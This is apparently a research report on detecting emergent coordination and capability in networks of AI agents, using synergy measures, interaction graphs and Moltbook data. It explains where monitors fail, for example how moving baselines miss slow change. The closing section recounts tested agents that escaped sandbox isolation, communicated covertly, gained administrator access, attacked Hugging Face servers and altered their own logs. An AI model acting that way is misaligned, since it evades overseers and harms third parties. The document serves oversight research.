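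That makes three equations with four unknowns, so the decomposition needs a further definition, usually of redundancy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a common choice, the minimum mutual information rule, which sets redundancy equal to the amount of information the less informative source carries. The choice of definition affects the measured synergy. Suppose a payment goes through only if two agents both approve it, and each approves half the time, independently. Under the minimum rule, the agents have 0.5 bits of synergy about the payment. Under another definition, which counts only what someone could disclose about the pair without revealing anything about either agent, the synergy is 0.31 bits.

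No definition is generally accepted, because some of the properties researchers want from one contradict each other. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) and *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) both report inconsistencies in partial information decomposition. The number of parts also grows quickly with the number of sources. Two sources give four parts, three give 18, and six give more than seven million, so nobody can carry out the full decomposition for even a small network. Applied work relies on pairs, triplets and summary scores instead.

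### Predicting the whole from its parts

The most widely used summary score comes from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, who extended the decomposition to systems that change over time. The researcher picks a feature V of the whole group that can be calculated from its members' states, such as total spending. V is emergent if it helps to predict the system's future in a way that no single member's state does. Checking this exactly takes too much data in a large group, so they derived a practical criterion:

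S = I(V now; V later) − the sum over all agents of I(agent now; V later).

The score compares how well the group feature predicts its own future with how well the agents predict it one by one. Imagine ten agents that each show a 0 or a 1 in every round. Each agent looks random, but the number of 1s stays even if it starts even and stays odd if it starts odd. Let the group feature V be whether that number is even or odd, with both equally likely at the start. V predicts its own future perfectly, which gives one bit of information, while no single agent predicts it at all, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1.

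If the probabilities are known exactly, a positive score proves that V is emergent under any definition of redundancy, but a negative score is inconclusive. For example, ten agents might all copy one bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and then never changes. V is the shared bit. It predicts its own future perfectly, but each agent also predicts V's future perfectly, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. Most people would call this group a single system, yet the practical criterion ranks it far below ten agents that ignore one another, which would score about zero.

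The formula subtracts the same shared bit ten times. This correctly keeps the lockstep group, which has no synergy, from getting a positive score, but it can also hide synergy in other groups. Suppose every agent shows two digits, one in lockstep and one following the even-or-odd rule, and V records both patterns. The group has one bit of synergy, but its score is 2 − 10 = −8.

*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding back the information that all n agents share, multiplied by n − 1. The lockstep group then scores −9 + 9 = 0 and the two-digit group −8 + 9 = 1, both correct. The paper also tests the correction on simulated birds and real fish, using the group's centre of mass as V. Ten simulated birds that flocked rigidly scored −1.39 without the correction and 0.66 with it. Real schools of ten fish, which visibly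 swim as a group, went from about zero to 0.98.

But the correction can make the score indicate emergence where there is none. Take ten agents that never interact, each keeping its own random bit, and let V be the full list of bits. V carries ten bits about its future and the agents carry one each, so the uncorrected score is correctly 10 − 10 = 0. Sas and colleagues estimate shared information with the minimum rule, which would count one bit as shared among these agents although they share nothing. The corrected score would be 9. This is a bigger concern for agents on unrelated jobs than for a tight school of fish, whose members do move alike. It is safer to report the uncorrected score, the correction and the terms used to calculate them.

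Redundancy also deserves attention. If a hundred trading agents run on the same model and react identically to a false report, they have no synergy, but together they could still cause a crash.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) turned these ideas into tests and applied them to groups of language-model agents. The agents played a guessing game in which each agent named a whole number from 0 to 50 every round, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know how many others were playing, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

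Agents that all think alike fail at this game. If the target is 127 and ten agents always make the same guess, their total is always a multiple of ten, so they keep swinging between 120 and 130. They can win if seven guess 13 and three guess 12, but they must take on these different roles without discussion, since they can influence one another only through the shared feedback.

Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third condition added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess and to complement them. Riedl repeated the experiment with 100 groups per condition on each of four other models: two sizes of Meta's Llama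 3.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.

For each agent, Riedl took the difference between its guess and an equal share of the target and classified it as high or low. The group feature V was the total error. Riedl then calculated three kinds of score.

The first, emergence capacity, measures synergy, which is the information about two agents' joint next guesses that is available only from their current guesses taken together. A group's score is the median over all its pairs (a group of ten agents has 45). This measure doesn't require choosing a V, which is useful in a network with no obvious group goal, but it can't detect patterns that appear only among three or more agents. The practical criterion can detect such patterns if V reflects them. The triplet test measures how much information three agents together provide about the group's next error, and how much of it is beyond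 what the best pair among them provides.

These scores mean little on their own, because unrelated series can appear dependent by chance when records are short. With the simplest estimator, two unrelated series of highs and lows show about 0.05 bits of mutual information after 15 rounds. The practical criterion subtracts ten such terms, so its score would be more than 0.4 bits too low even if the agents acted independently. Riedl therefore compared every group with shuffled versions of its own record, which have much the same bias.

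Both tests treat the record as a table with a row for each round and a column for each agent. One test shuffles the guesses within each row. This preserves each round's total but removes consistent differences between agents, such as one always guessing low. If the real table scores higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the score depended on stable roles. The other test shifts the columns in time relative to one another. Each agent's habits and learning are preserved, but its guesses no longer line up with the guesses others made in the same round. If the score drops, it depended on shared timing.

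Riedl's appendix describes a different version of the time test, which moves blocks of two rounds for all agents together. This keeps simultaneous guesses together and disrupts only the order of events over longer periods, so it is a weaker test of shared timing. Anyone who reuses the method should decide which version they need.

### What the groups did

The evidence for synergy among GPT-4.1 agents was very strong when pooled across groups. The practical criterion, corrected for chance and for trends over time, was above zero in all three conditions, and so was emergence capacity in the pooled shuffling test. Genewein and colleagues had asked whether a group of near-identical language models can achieve synergy at all, and these results show that it can in this statistical sense.

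Giving the agents personas made them differ more from one another, and telling them to think about the other agents increased these differences further. Some consistently guessed higher or lower than the rest, while others adjusted at their own pace. Which personas a group received made no detectable difference. The instruction to think about others also tied the agents' behavior to the group's goal, since three agents jointly carried significant information about the group's next error only in that condition. However, the best pair carried nearly all of this information, so there was little sign of complex coordination among all three.

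None of this made GPT-4.1 groups significantly more successful. Riedl found that neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). One more unit of redundancy multiplied the effect of synergy on the odds of success by about 1.27. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need enough in common to pursue the same goal and enough difference to contribute complementary guesses. This is plausible and matches research on human teams, but the evidence is one regression on data from one game. A separate analysis tested whether the instruction to think about others improved success by raising synergy, and the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

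Results on the other models were mixed. The three figures in each cell below are for the plain, persona and thinking-about-others conditions.

| Model | Groups that won (%) | Groups whose agents differed consistently (%) | Pooled p-value for the practical criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11, 14, 5.5 | 86, 92, 80 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53, 59, 61 | 68, 77, 86 | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60, 75, 71 | 64, 77, 86 | 0.66 |
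| Qwen3 | 51, 71, 58 | 89, 94, 97 | 0.0002 |

The smallest model's agents differed from one another in most groups but still nearly always lost, so distinct roles are not enough to win. Gemini won most often, but its pooled shuffling test showed no synergy. Another version of the test did show synergy in two conditions. Agents running Qwen3, a reasoning model, could get stuck trying to work out why 8 had been too low and 9 too high, when the explanation was that other agents had changed their guesses. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

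Synergy in this game also does not imply that the group is more capable than a single agent. One agent guessing the total directly could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine rounds by halving the range each time. Coordination is needed only because the game divides the guess among ten players, and Riedl did not claim that a group would outperform a single agent.

### Watching a single network

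About 3.5 per cent of the individual GPT-4.1 groups (21 of 600) had a p-value below 0.05 on the practical criterion, fewer than the 30 or so expected by chance. Yet the pooled p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶, both overall and in each condition.

These figures are compatible because pooling can detect a small shift that almost all groups share. Riedl combined the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. If there were no effect, the p-values would have a geometric mean of about 0.37. Two hundred groups with a geometric mean of about 0.18 would give a pooled p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, even if hardly any of the individual p-values fell below 0.05. In the same way, tossing 600 slightly biased coins a few times each would reveal a shared bias that a few tosses of one coin would not.

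Someone responsible for one network has only that network's result to go on. An alarm set to sound at p < 0.05 would have gone off in 3.5 per cent of Riedl's groups, and it should go off in about 5 per cent of groups with no coordination at all. On this evidence, the practical criterion is useless as an alarm for a single network with a short record.

A deployed network would produce far more data than a guessing game. Its monitor could divide months of logs into windows and pool them, but Fisher's method requires independence, and neighbouring windows are not independent. Pooling over a long period also assumes that the network's behaviour stays the same, while a warning system is meant to detect when it changes. Longer records make the test more sensitive but delay the warning. A laboratory could avoid this trade-off by running 200 copies of the network in a sandbox. That would test the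 design, but it would miss anything the deployed network had developed through its own history.

Emergence capacity does better on single groups. It was significant in about 32 per cent of them, six times the rate expected by chance. The rate was 37 per cent in the plain condition, 44 per cent with personas, and only 18 per cent when the agents were told to think about one another. This is a problem for monitoring, because the test would have flagged the fewest groups in the condition where behaviour was most closely tied to the shared goal.

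The ranking also changes with the analysis. Riedl repeated the test with three categories of guess instead of two. After removing simple time trends, synergy was significant in the plain and persona conditions but not in the thinking-about-others condition (p = 0.991). After removing what agents would do if each halved its range and ignored the others, synergy was significant only in the thinking-about-others condition (p = 0.025). Riedl prefers the second analysis because it separates coordination from agents following the same feedback. That is reasonable in a game where we know what an uncoordinated player would do, but nobody has such a baseline for a network of agents that write code, buy services and answer email.

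The experiment is still a convenient test case for a monitor, because researchers can strengthen or weaken the coordination by changing the prompts. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and agents trained to work together could well produce a stronger signal.

### Synergy before a phase transition

Synergy is common in very simple systems. Two coins and a rule can produce it, and so can a payment that needs two approvals. Rosas and colleagues found a positive practical score in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and Riedl notes that higher-order structure also arises among simple learning agents and in models of contagion. Synergy alone is therefore no reason to worry about a network, though a change in it could be more informative.

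The best evidence for this comes from physics. In *Synergy as a warning sign of transitions*, Marinazzo, Angelini and colleagues (2019) simulated the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism in which spins on a grid each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. When the coupling between neighbours is weak, the grid is disordered. Above a critical coupling of about 0.44, most spins point the same way. Marinazzo and colleagues measured how much information two neighbours of a spin jointly provided about it as the coupling increased.

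Redundancy peaked at the transition, but synergy peaked earlier, while the grid was still disordered. The early peak was much clearer when predicting the spin's next state from its neighbours than when inferring its present one. Two definitions of redundancy gave the same result. Detecting the early peak required observing only three spins, whereas an earlier precursor required observing the whole grid. If agent networks behaved like this, a monitor could follow a few triplets of agents and watch for synergy to rise and then fall while redundancy kept rising.

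The result may not transfer easily to networks of AI agents. Every spin follows the same rule and has the same number of neighbours, and the simulation ran 1,000 times at each of 50 temperatures, with 100,000 updates per run. No operator will have that much data from a network held in a steady state. The result also depended on the choice of spins, since one of the four pairs that Marinazzo and colleagues compared showed no early peak. Most importantly, a monitor can recognise a peak only once synergy has started to fall. While synergy is rising, the monitor cannot tell how much further it will rise or whether a transition will follow. This is only a promising hypothesis until someone finds the same sequence in a group of language-model agents.

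### Should claims of emergence rest on this?

AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for interactions inside a model, for the advantage of a group over its members and for the benefits of people working with AI. Riedl and Rosas argued in October 2026 that without a common definition, nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them. They call a system's behaviour emergent only if the parts carry synergistic information about an outcome relevant to the task. They add that emergence in this sense, unlike the sudden "emergent abilities" of single models, does not depend on how someone scores performance.

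Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the result still depends on choices other than scoring. The theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look or how to define redundancy. In Riedl's experiment, changing the number of categories and the baseline reversed which condition showed synergy. The dependence on scoring has mostly moved to these choices, at another stage of the analysis. Riedl and Rosas respond with a reporting checklist, under which researchers would state each choice, try an alternative, compare the results with suitable shuffles, and confirm that the software recovers the right answer on known cases such as exclusive-or. This would make claims easier to challenge, which is much of what Riedl and Rosas want.

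Simpler measures are useful but may not be enough. Mutual information is easier to estimate, and O-information gives the net balance between redundancy and synergy in groups too large for the full decomposition. Riedl and Rosas agree that researchers should keep using such measures, but point out that a net balance can't distinguish a group with high redundancy and high synergy from a group with little of either. This difference matters for monitoring because Riedl's groups did best with both.

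Another objection is that attention inside a model, coordination among agents and human-AI teamwork are different phenomena that happen to fit the same equations. Riedl and Rosas reply that the test is whether findings in one area lead to correct predictions in another. Few such predictions have been tested. The most persuasive evidence they cite comes from language models, where disabling the components with the most synergy harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones did. A comparable experiment on a network would remove or replace the agents with the highest synergy and check whether the group's performance collapsed. Without such an intervention, a synergy score measures a pattern in behaviour but doesn't identify its cause.

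Their definition is also too broad for monitoring capability. An agent may already know how to do something but reveal it only when another agent asks the right question. Riedl and Rosas, discussing people working with AI, count such knowledge as synergy because it appears only when both are present. Under the definition of collective capability used here, the ability belongs to the agent that already had it, and a good prompt would bring it out without the group.

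Synergy can also change when capability does not. Riedl and Rosas list partial observability, where each agent sees only some of the relevant facts, among the conditions that increase synergy. An operator could therefore raise a network's synergy just by restricting which files each agent may open, so a monitor needs a log of changes to prompts, permissions and membership alongside the scores.

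## Changes in who works with whom and who holds the resources

Agents that regularly solve problems together have to pass work to one another, and they will probably keep many of the same partners from month to month. A monitor can look for the stable, densely linked cores that Tomašev and colleagues describe only if it has a record of which agents dealt with each other.

### Building the interaction graph

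A monitor starts by turning each log entry into a link with a sender, a receiver, a type and a time. For example, agent A might message B, delegate a task to B, pay B, or write a file that B later reads. The monitor should keep these types separate at first, since paying an agent and greeting it are different relationships. It then picks a period, such as a week, and adds up the links between each pair of agents. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) builds a graph like this for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Its software identifies each event by source, type, target and time, so it doesn't count an event twice when it reads the same page again.

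The direction of a link is partly a convention. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), another study of Moltbook, a comment creates a link from the commenter to the post's author, and a reply creates a link from the replier to the commenter. Neither link shows that the agent who received the comment or reply read it.

When agents interact only through a shared environment, the log doesn't record a sender or receiver. It may show that A edited a file at 10:02 and C edited it at 10:09, but not whether C was reacting to A. Mukherjee and colleagues instead use timing, recording an episode when at least five agents comment on or upvote the same post within ten minutes. They then link every pair of agents in the episode. This method doesn't capture the direction of influence, and it misses agents that read the post and acted on it somewhere else. It also links agents that never noticed each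 other. If 100 agents respond to one popular post, the method adds 4,950 links.

Linking every pair of agents in an episode automatically creates triangles, so five agents produce ten links and ten triangles. This accounts for some of the high clustering that Mukherjee and colleagues report in this graph (0.61, where 1 means that all of an agent's partners are also linked to each other). The number of episodes also depends heavily on the rule for defining one, ranging from 2,058 to 7,485 across six combinations of group size and time window.

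A monitor can reduce false links between agents by keeping only the links that chance would not explain. Suppose two agents each edited 20 of a project's 100 files. If they chose independently, they would share four files on average, so only a much larger overlap, such as 15, would suggest a link. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) applied a test of this kind to Moltbook's communities. It linked two communities only if significantly more agents were active in both than a random network would produce, after allowing for how active each agent was and how popular each community was. The same test would work for agents that share files, although two agents reacting to the same outside news could still look like partners.

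Some logs will not be available at all. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that only an organisation that governs every agent can oversee the whole system. When several organisations share a platform, none of them can do this, and the open internet has no central authority. If a core had members in five companies, each company might see only a few of its own agents dealing with outsiders.

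### Five structural indicators

To find candidate cores, a monitor can use a clustering algorithm such as Louvain, which divides the graph into groups with more internal links than expected by chance. Louvain makes random choices, so two runs on the same graph may give different groups. Di Ciocco and colleagues ran it repeatedly and kept the best division. A monitor should also check how much the groups differ between runs on the same week's data, so that it doesn't mistake this variation for a change between weeks.

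| Indicator | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Density of a subgroup | 2L / (n(n − 1)), for n agents with L linked pairs | Ten agents, 36 of 45 possible pairs linked: 0.8 |
| Persistence of membership | Agents in the subgroup in both periods / agents in it in either period | 8 / 12 = 0.67 |
| Concentration of compute or funds | s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N², where s_i is the share of holder i | One holder has half, nine split the rest equally: 0.28 |
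| Agent creation rate | Agents created by agents during a period / agents active at its start | 50 created in a day among 1,000: 5% a day |
| Tool creation rate | Tools first used during a period / agents active at its start | 20 new tools in a day among 1,000: 2% a day |

Density is hard to interpret for a whole network because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the population. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, built a comment network with 22,620 agents and 68,207 directed links, about three outgoing links per agent, and found a density of 0.000133. If the population doubled and every agent still had three outgoing links, the density would halve even though agents worked together as closely as before. It is more useful to compare the density inside a subgroup with the density of links between that subgroup and the rest of the network.

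Economists measure how concentrated a market is by adding up the squares of the holders' shares. The sum equals 1 when one holder has everything and 1/N when N holders have equal shares. Dividing 1 by the sum gives an effective number of holders, so a concentration of 0.28 corresponds to about 3.6 equal holders. The monitor has to decide whether to count each agent, owner or whole core as a "holder", and this choice can greatly change the result.

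At a creation rate of 5 per cent a day, a population doubles in about two weeks if nobody deletes any agents. One agent that creates hundreds of others may not be visible in an average, so the monitor should also record the highest rate for any single agent. Tools are harder to count, because a renamed copy of a search tool adds nothing to what the network can do, whereas a program that lets agents open bank accounts might add a lot. Counting only tools that agents other than the creator go on to use would exclude many of the trivial ones, but would delay the count somewhat.

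Each indicator can rise for harmless reasons, so Tomašev and colleagues pay particular attention to a sudden jump in problem-solving across the group that comes with resource accumulation and greater coordination. They don't explain why they chose this combination, but two reasons seem to follow from their wider argument.

A jump in problem-solving may just mean that a developer released a better model, which would raise every agent's score even if the agents never communicated. If coordination increased at the same time, the network is a more plausible source of the gain. Resources matter because a capable group could use them to pay for more agents and tools, solve more problems and earn more. Tomašev and colleagues worry that such a group might outcompete the rest of the market and use its gains to resist attempts to restrain it.

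A core that formed before the jump may have caused it, but if the jump came first, the owners may simply have bought more of an agent team that was already working well.

### When a core replaces its members

Suppose a core has ten members in March, and by April two have left and two have joined. Eight agents belong to the core in both months and twelve belong in at least one, so the persistence is 8/12, or 0.67.

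Suppose instead that the operator restarts all ten agents overnight as copies with the same models, instructions, memories and tasks, but new identifiers. No identifier appears in both months and twenty appear in at least one, so the persistence is 0/20. This value suggests that the core has dissolved, although only the identifiers have changed. Conversely, if the operator keeps the ten identifiers but installs different models and instructions behind them, the persistence is 1 even though the agents have changed.

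Tomašev and colleagues think that methods for finding subgroups in human networks may need extending for agent networks, partly because agents, unlike people, can copy themselves. They propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, a permanent cryptographic identifier tied to its legal owner. If each copy also carried a record of its parent, a monitor could treat it as a continuation of the original. No such system covers the open internet, and Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

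Without reliable identifiers, a monitor can match agents by role. It describes each agent by the kinds of tasks it receives, the tools it uses and where it sends its results. It then pairs the group's March members with its April members so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and counts the pairs that are similar enough to count as matches. If m pairs match between groups of a and b agents, the persistence is m / (a + b − m). Ten copies in the same ten roles give 10/10, and eight matches between two groups of ten give 8/12.

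Role matching can confuse a core with another team that does the same job. If two companies each run a planner, a programmer and a reviewer, their planners look interchangeable until the monitor also compares their customers, files and payment accounts. Matching by behaviour, where the monitor asks agents the same questions and compares the answers, has a similar weakness because agents with the same model and prompt will answer alike wherever they work. Requiring a match on both role and behaviour is safer.

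### Tracking behaviour from the outside

Tomašev and colleagues suggest detecting abrupt changes in behaviour with the method in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025). The method needs only the agents' answers, so it works on agents whose models and instructions are secret. It also gives a distance between any two agents on any two dates, which behavioural matching requires, although Bridgeford and Helm did not design it to match copies.

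The researcher asks every agent the same questions several times on each date. A language model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists, and the researcher averages each agent's lists for each question. The distance between two agents is the distance between their tables of averages. Multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, then places every agent on every date as a point on one map, preserving these distances as closely as possible, so an agent whose answers change moves across the map.

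Some movement on the map is random variation in the answers. To test for this, the researcher randomly redistributes one agent's answers between two dates and compares the real distance with the shuffled versions, a method also used in Riedl's guessing game. Testing a whole group takes less computation if the researcher leaves the map as it is and randomly swaps the two dates for some of the agents.

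Bridgeford and Helm studied 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress, all running the same small Mistral model. For each of 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, every agent answered 100 questions on public health, 100 on general politics and 100 on sweets and chocolate. It answered each question 25 times, using the two most relevant tweets its politician had posted up to that date. This produced more than ten million answers in total. Covid-19 should have changed the health answers most and the answers about sweets least.

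The four largest shifts in the health answers all fell within the first two years of the pandemic. Bridgeford and Helm ranked the shifts by size and by closeness to the middle of that period, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.51 for health (p = 0.014), 0.34 for politics (p = 0.11) and 0.01 for sweets. The results of the group test mostly matched those of the combined individual tests, with a correlation of 0.62 across all agents.

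However, these agents never talked to each other. They only read tweets by human politicians, who did talk to each other. The study shows that the method can detect the effect of an outside event on many agents, but not that it can detect a core forming. The method also can't distinguish between shifts caused by a new model, a new database, different tools or a change in the environment.

The individual test flagged 5 to 10 per cent of unchanged agents in simulations, against a target of 5 per cent. With 99 agents, that would be about five to ten false detections at every comparison. Asking each question more often reduces them, and the group test's false-detection rate stayed close to 5 per cent in most settings. The control questions are perhaps the most useful part of the design. A monitor could ask a suspected core about its own work and about an unrelated subject, and discount changes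 that appear equally in both.

### What the Moltbook data show

Moltbook is the largest population of interacting agents that outsiders have studied closely. Agents post, comment and vote in themed communities, much as people do on Reddit. Many run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that activates an agent on a schedule and has it follow instructions from the site. Between 28 January and 31 July 2026, Di Ciocco and colleagues counted 3.3 million posts and 17.7 million comments from 183,565 accounts. About three quarters of these accounts never commented.

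Other datasets give very different totals. Li's covers two weeks and contains 447,043 comments. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counted 1.8 million by 8 February, and Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, report that agents wrote 2.2 million on a single day that week. Differences in how the researchers collected and filtered the data may explain part of the gap. Any density or concentration calculated from one of these datasets could therefore be far from the true value for the whole platform.

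The studies agree that a small minority of agents received or produced much of the activity. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the top 1 per cent of agents accounted for 29 per cent of engagement. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), the top 10 per cent received nearly half of all interactions, and clustering was higher than in nearly all the human networks used for comparison.

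Li found four accounts that wrote 11.4, 9.9, 7.6 and 3.5 per cent of the comments in one part of the data, 32.4 per cent in total, almost all on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four, although their comments were more varied than that would suggest. Counting the four accounts as one holder raises their contribution to the sum of squared shares from 0.03 to 0.105.

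Ownership of agents was also concentrated across the site. Li cites the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts owned the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 agents each.

Li estimated how many agents acted without human prompting by measuring how regularly they posted. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous, since they seemed to follow a schedule, and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this rule, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral themes, including a religion about crustaceans and manifestos against humanity, and none began with an account classified as autonomous.

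The rule probably misses many autonomous agents. Suppose an agent wakes at fixed intervals and each time posts with probability p, independently of its earlier choices. Its score is √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three quarters of its wake-ups. If it posts on one in ten, it scores 0.95, close to the human-influenced range, although nobody prompted it. Outages also distort the score. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours in early February, and one gap of that length among twenty regular four-hour intervals raises the score from 0 to about 1.4, so the calculation has to exclude that gap.

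Li uses the outage to check the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards, and 88 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 37 per cent overall. But Li also attributes a high share of autonomous accounts over the next few days to scheduled agents not needing manual reconnection, which contradicts the first explanation. The ownership figures make the finding of heavy human involvement credible, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

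The network showed little sign of a lasting core of agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found no persistent hubs in the daily interaction graphs up to 8 February, despite the network's size. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, episodes of activity around posts lasted about four minutes on average. Agents also rarely returned each other's attention. Li found reciprocity of about 1 per cent, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3 per cent, compared with the 22 to 60 per cent they cite for human platforms. Of 629 accounts that Li first classified as autonomous, 474 posted nothing in the later part of the study.

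Moltbook therefore had high clustering and high concentration without a stable group of agents working together. Relying on those two indicators would have raised a false alarm, while persistence and reciprocity correctly indicated that there was no such group. This is only one platform, and its public comments are a poor proxy for delegated tasks, payments or compute. A stable group could have worked through private channels without appearing in any of these datasets. Some payments may be traceable, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 Ethereum addresses in the posts, 3,529 of them with confirmed transaction histories, but nobody seems to have built a payment graph from them.

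### Growth, new products and moving baselines

Moltbook also shows that a product change can easily alter a graph. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to identify six changes in 40 days. Comments peaked at 2.2 million a day between 4 and 6 February. About a week later, agents were creating nearly 149,000 posts a day but fewer than 10,000 comments. After 1 March, a redesign of the scheduled instructions halved the number of daily posts. They attribute all three shifts to changes in the instructions. A graph built from comments would have almost stopped gaining links within about a week, even if the agents' abilities had stayed the same.

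An ordinary software update could just as easily look like consolidation. If the vendor of a network of 1,000 agents gave each one four permanent helpers, the agent creation rate would be 400 per cent that day. The network would then contain 1,000 tightly linked teams whose membership hardly changed, but it might be doing exactly the same work as before. If the product were popular, compute would also become more concentrated in the vendor's hands. Comparing these agents with similar ones that hadn't yet received the update would help show whether anything else had changed.

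Growth in the whole network can also hide growth in its core. Suppose a core uses 10 of a network's 100 units of compute, and a year later it uses 30 of 400. The core's compute has tripled, but its share has fallen from 10 to 7.5 per cent. A monitor that tracks only shares would show only a decline, so it needs to report the amounts too.

Monitoring can allow for growth and learning by comparing each week with recent weeks instead of a fixed starting period. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested both approaches on five simulated agents that learned by questioning one another about facts, some of which kept changing. They reduced the map of the agents' behaviour to a single number at each step. With a fixed baseline, the agents' normal development set off repeated warnings, most of which were avoided by using a baseline of only the latest 200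 steps.

Helm and colleagues then made one agent gradually replace its answers with a fixed, useless phrase until it did so 75 per cent of the time. When this took 10 steps, the moving baseline detected it clearly. When it took 800 steps, the baseline moved along with the change and mostly missed it, while the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed low. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between flagging legitimate learning and missing slow change. Their map also used data from the whole run, whereas a live monitor would not have data from later steps.

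The trade-off may be less severe for resources than for behaviour. Agents that learn will change how they answer questions, but learning alone doesn't give them control of more money or compute. A monitor could therefore use a moving baseline for behaviour and a fixed one for the resources each core controls. A person could check any large departure against the record of purchases and product releases.

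## Unsanctioned coordination in two observed groups

The agents on Moltbook had permission to talk to one another, so their messages were not a sign of autonomy. Messages are much stronger evidence of autonomy when the operator has tried to keep the agents apart. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in separate sandboxes found a way to exchange messages and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, Google DeepMind published a study of 100 agents that could communicate freely but had been told not to cheat, and some of them cheated anyway. Detailed logs from both groups make it possible to work out which signs of autonomy appeared and how early someone could have seen them.

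### From the first note to the attack

Most of the evidence on the first group comes from two reports published on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report on the incident and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote the latter with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

The agents worked in isolated environments, but they could all download software from Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI hosted internally. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in the repository asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff traced the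 origins of this practice to 7 May in a conference talk, while the company's written report describes an agent that accidentally left a file in the repository on 8 May.

By 26 May, agents had used information from these notes to get onto the internet, and a month later they had administrator access to the repository. Their traffic took it offline on 4 July. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy on 6 July and resumed testing the next day. The switch erased all the messages.

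The tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, and METR found that agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 95 per cent of those later involved in the attack ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

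Agents were exchanging messages again by 17:00 UTC on 8 July, and later that evening one of them started what became the main message board. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953, with about a third fewer messages in the second three hours than in the first. Someone monitoring the board for accelerating growth might have concluded that activity was declining. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, partly because OpenAI had launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

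Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the lowest number that fits "tens of thousands", the 1,200 that used the board were just 6 per cent of those under test. An indicator averaged over all the agents would hardly have changed.

On the morning of 9 July, the board's founder asked whether any agent had credentials for Hugging Face, where it hoped to find useful records of earlier test runs. Another agent posted working credentials on 10 July and found a way to read files from one of the company's servers early the next morning. By that afternoon, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack had risen from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. In all, about 700 agents took part. They first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. A large fraction of the agents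 stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### When people noticed

| Sign | First recorded | When people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between agents that OpenAI meant to isolate | 12–13 May; again on 8 July | About 26 May; 27 June |
| Agents directing other agents | Possibly 26 June; on a large scale from 9 July | After 19 July |
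| Agents calling the group a "collective" | 8–9 July | After 19 July |
| Agents risking their own runs for the group | 9 July | After 19 July |
| A request for access to Hugging Face | 9 July | 20 July |
| Agents altering their own logs | 9 July | METR's investigators learned of it in mid-August |
| Hundreds of agents joining the attack | 11 July | 20 July |

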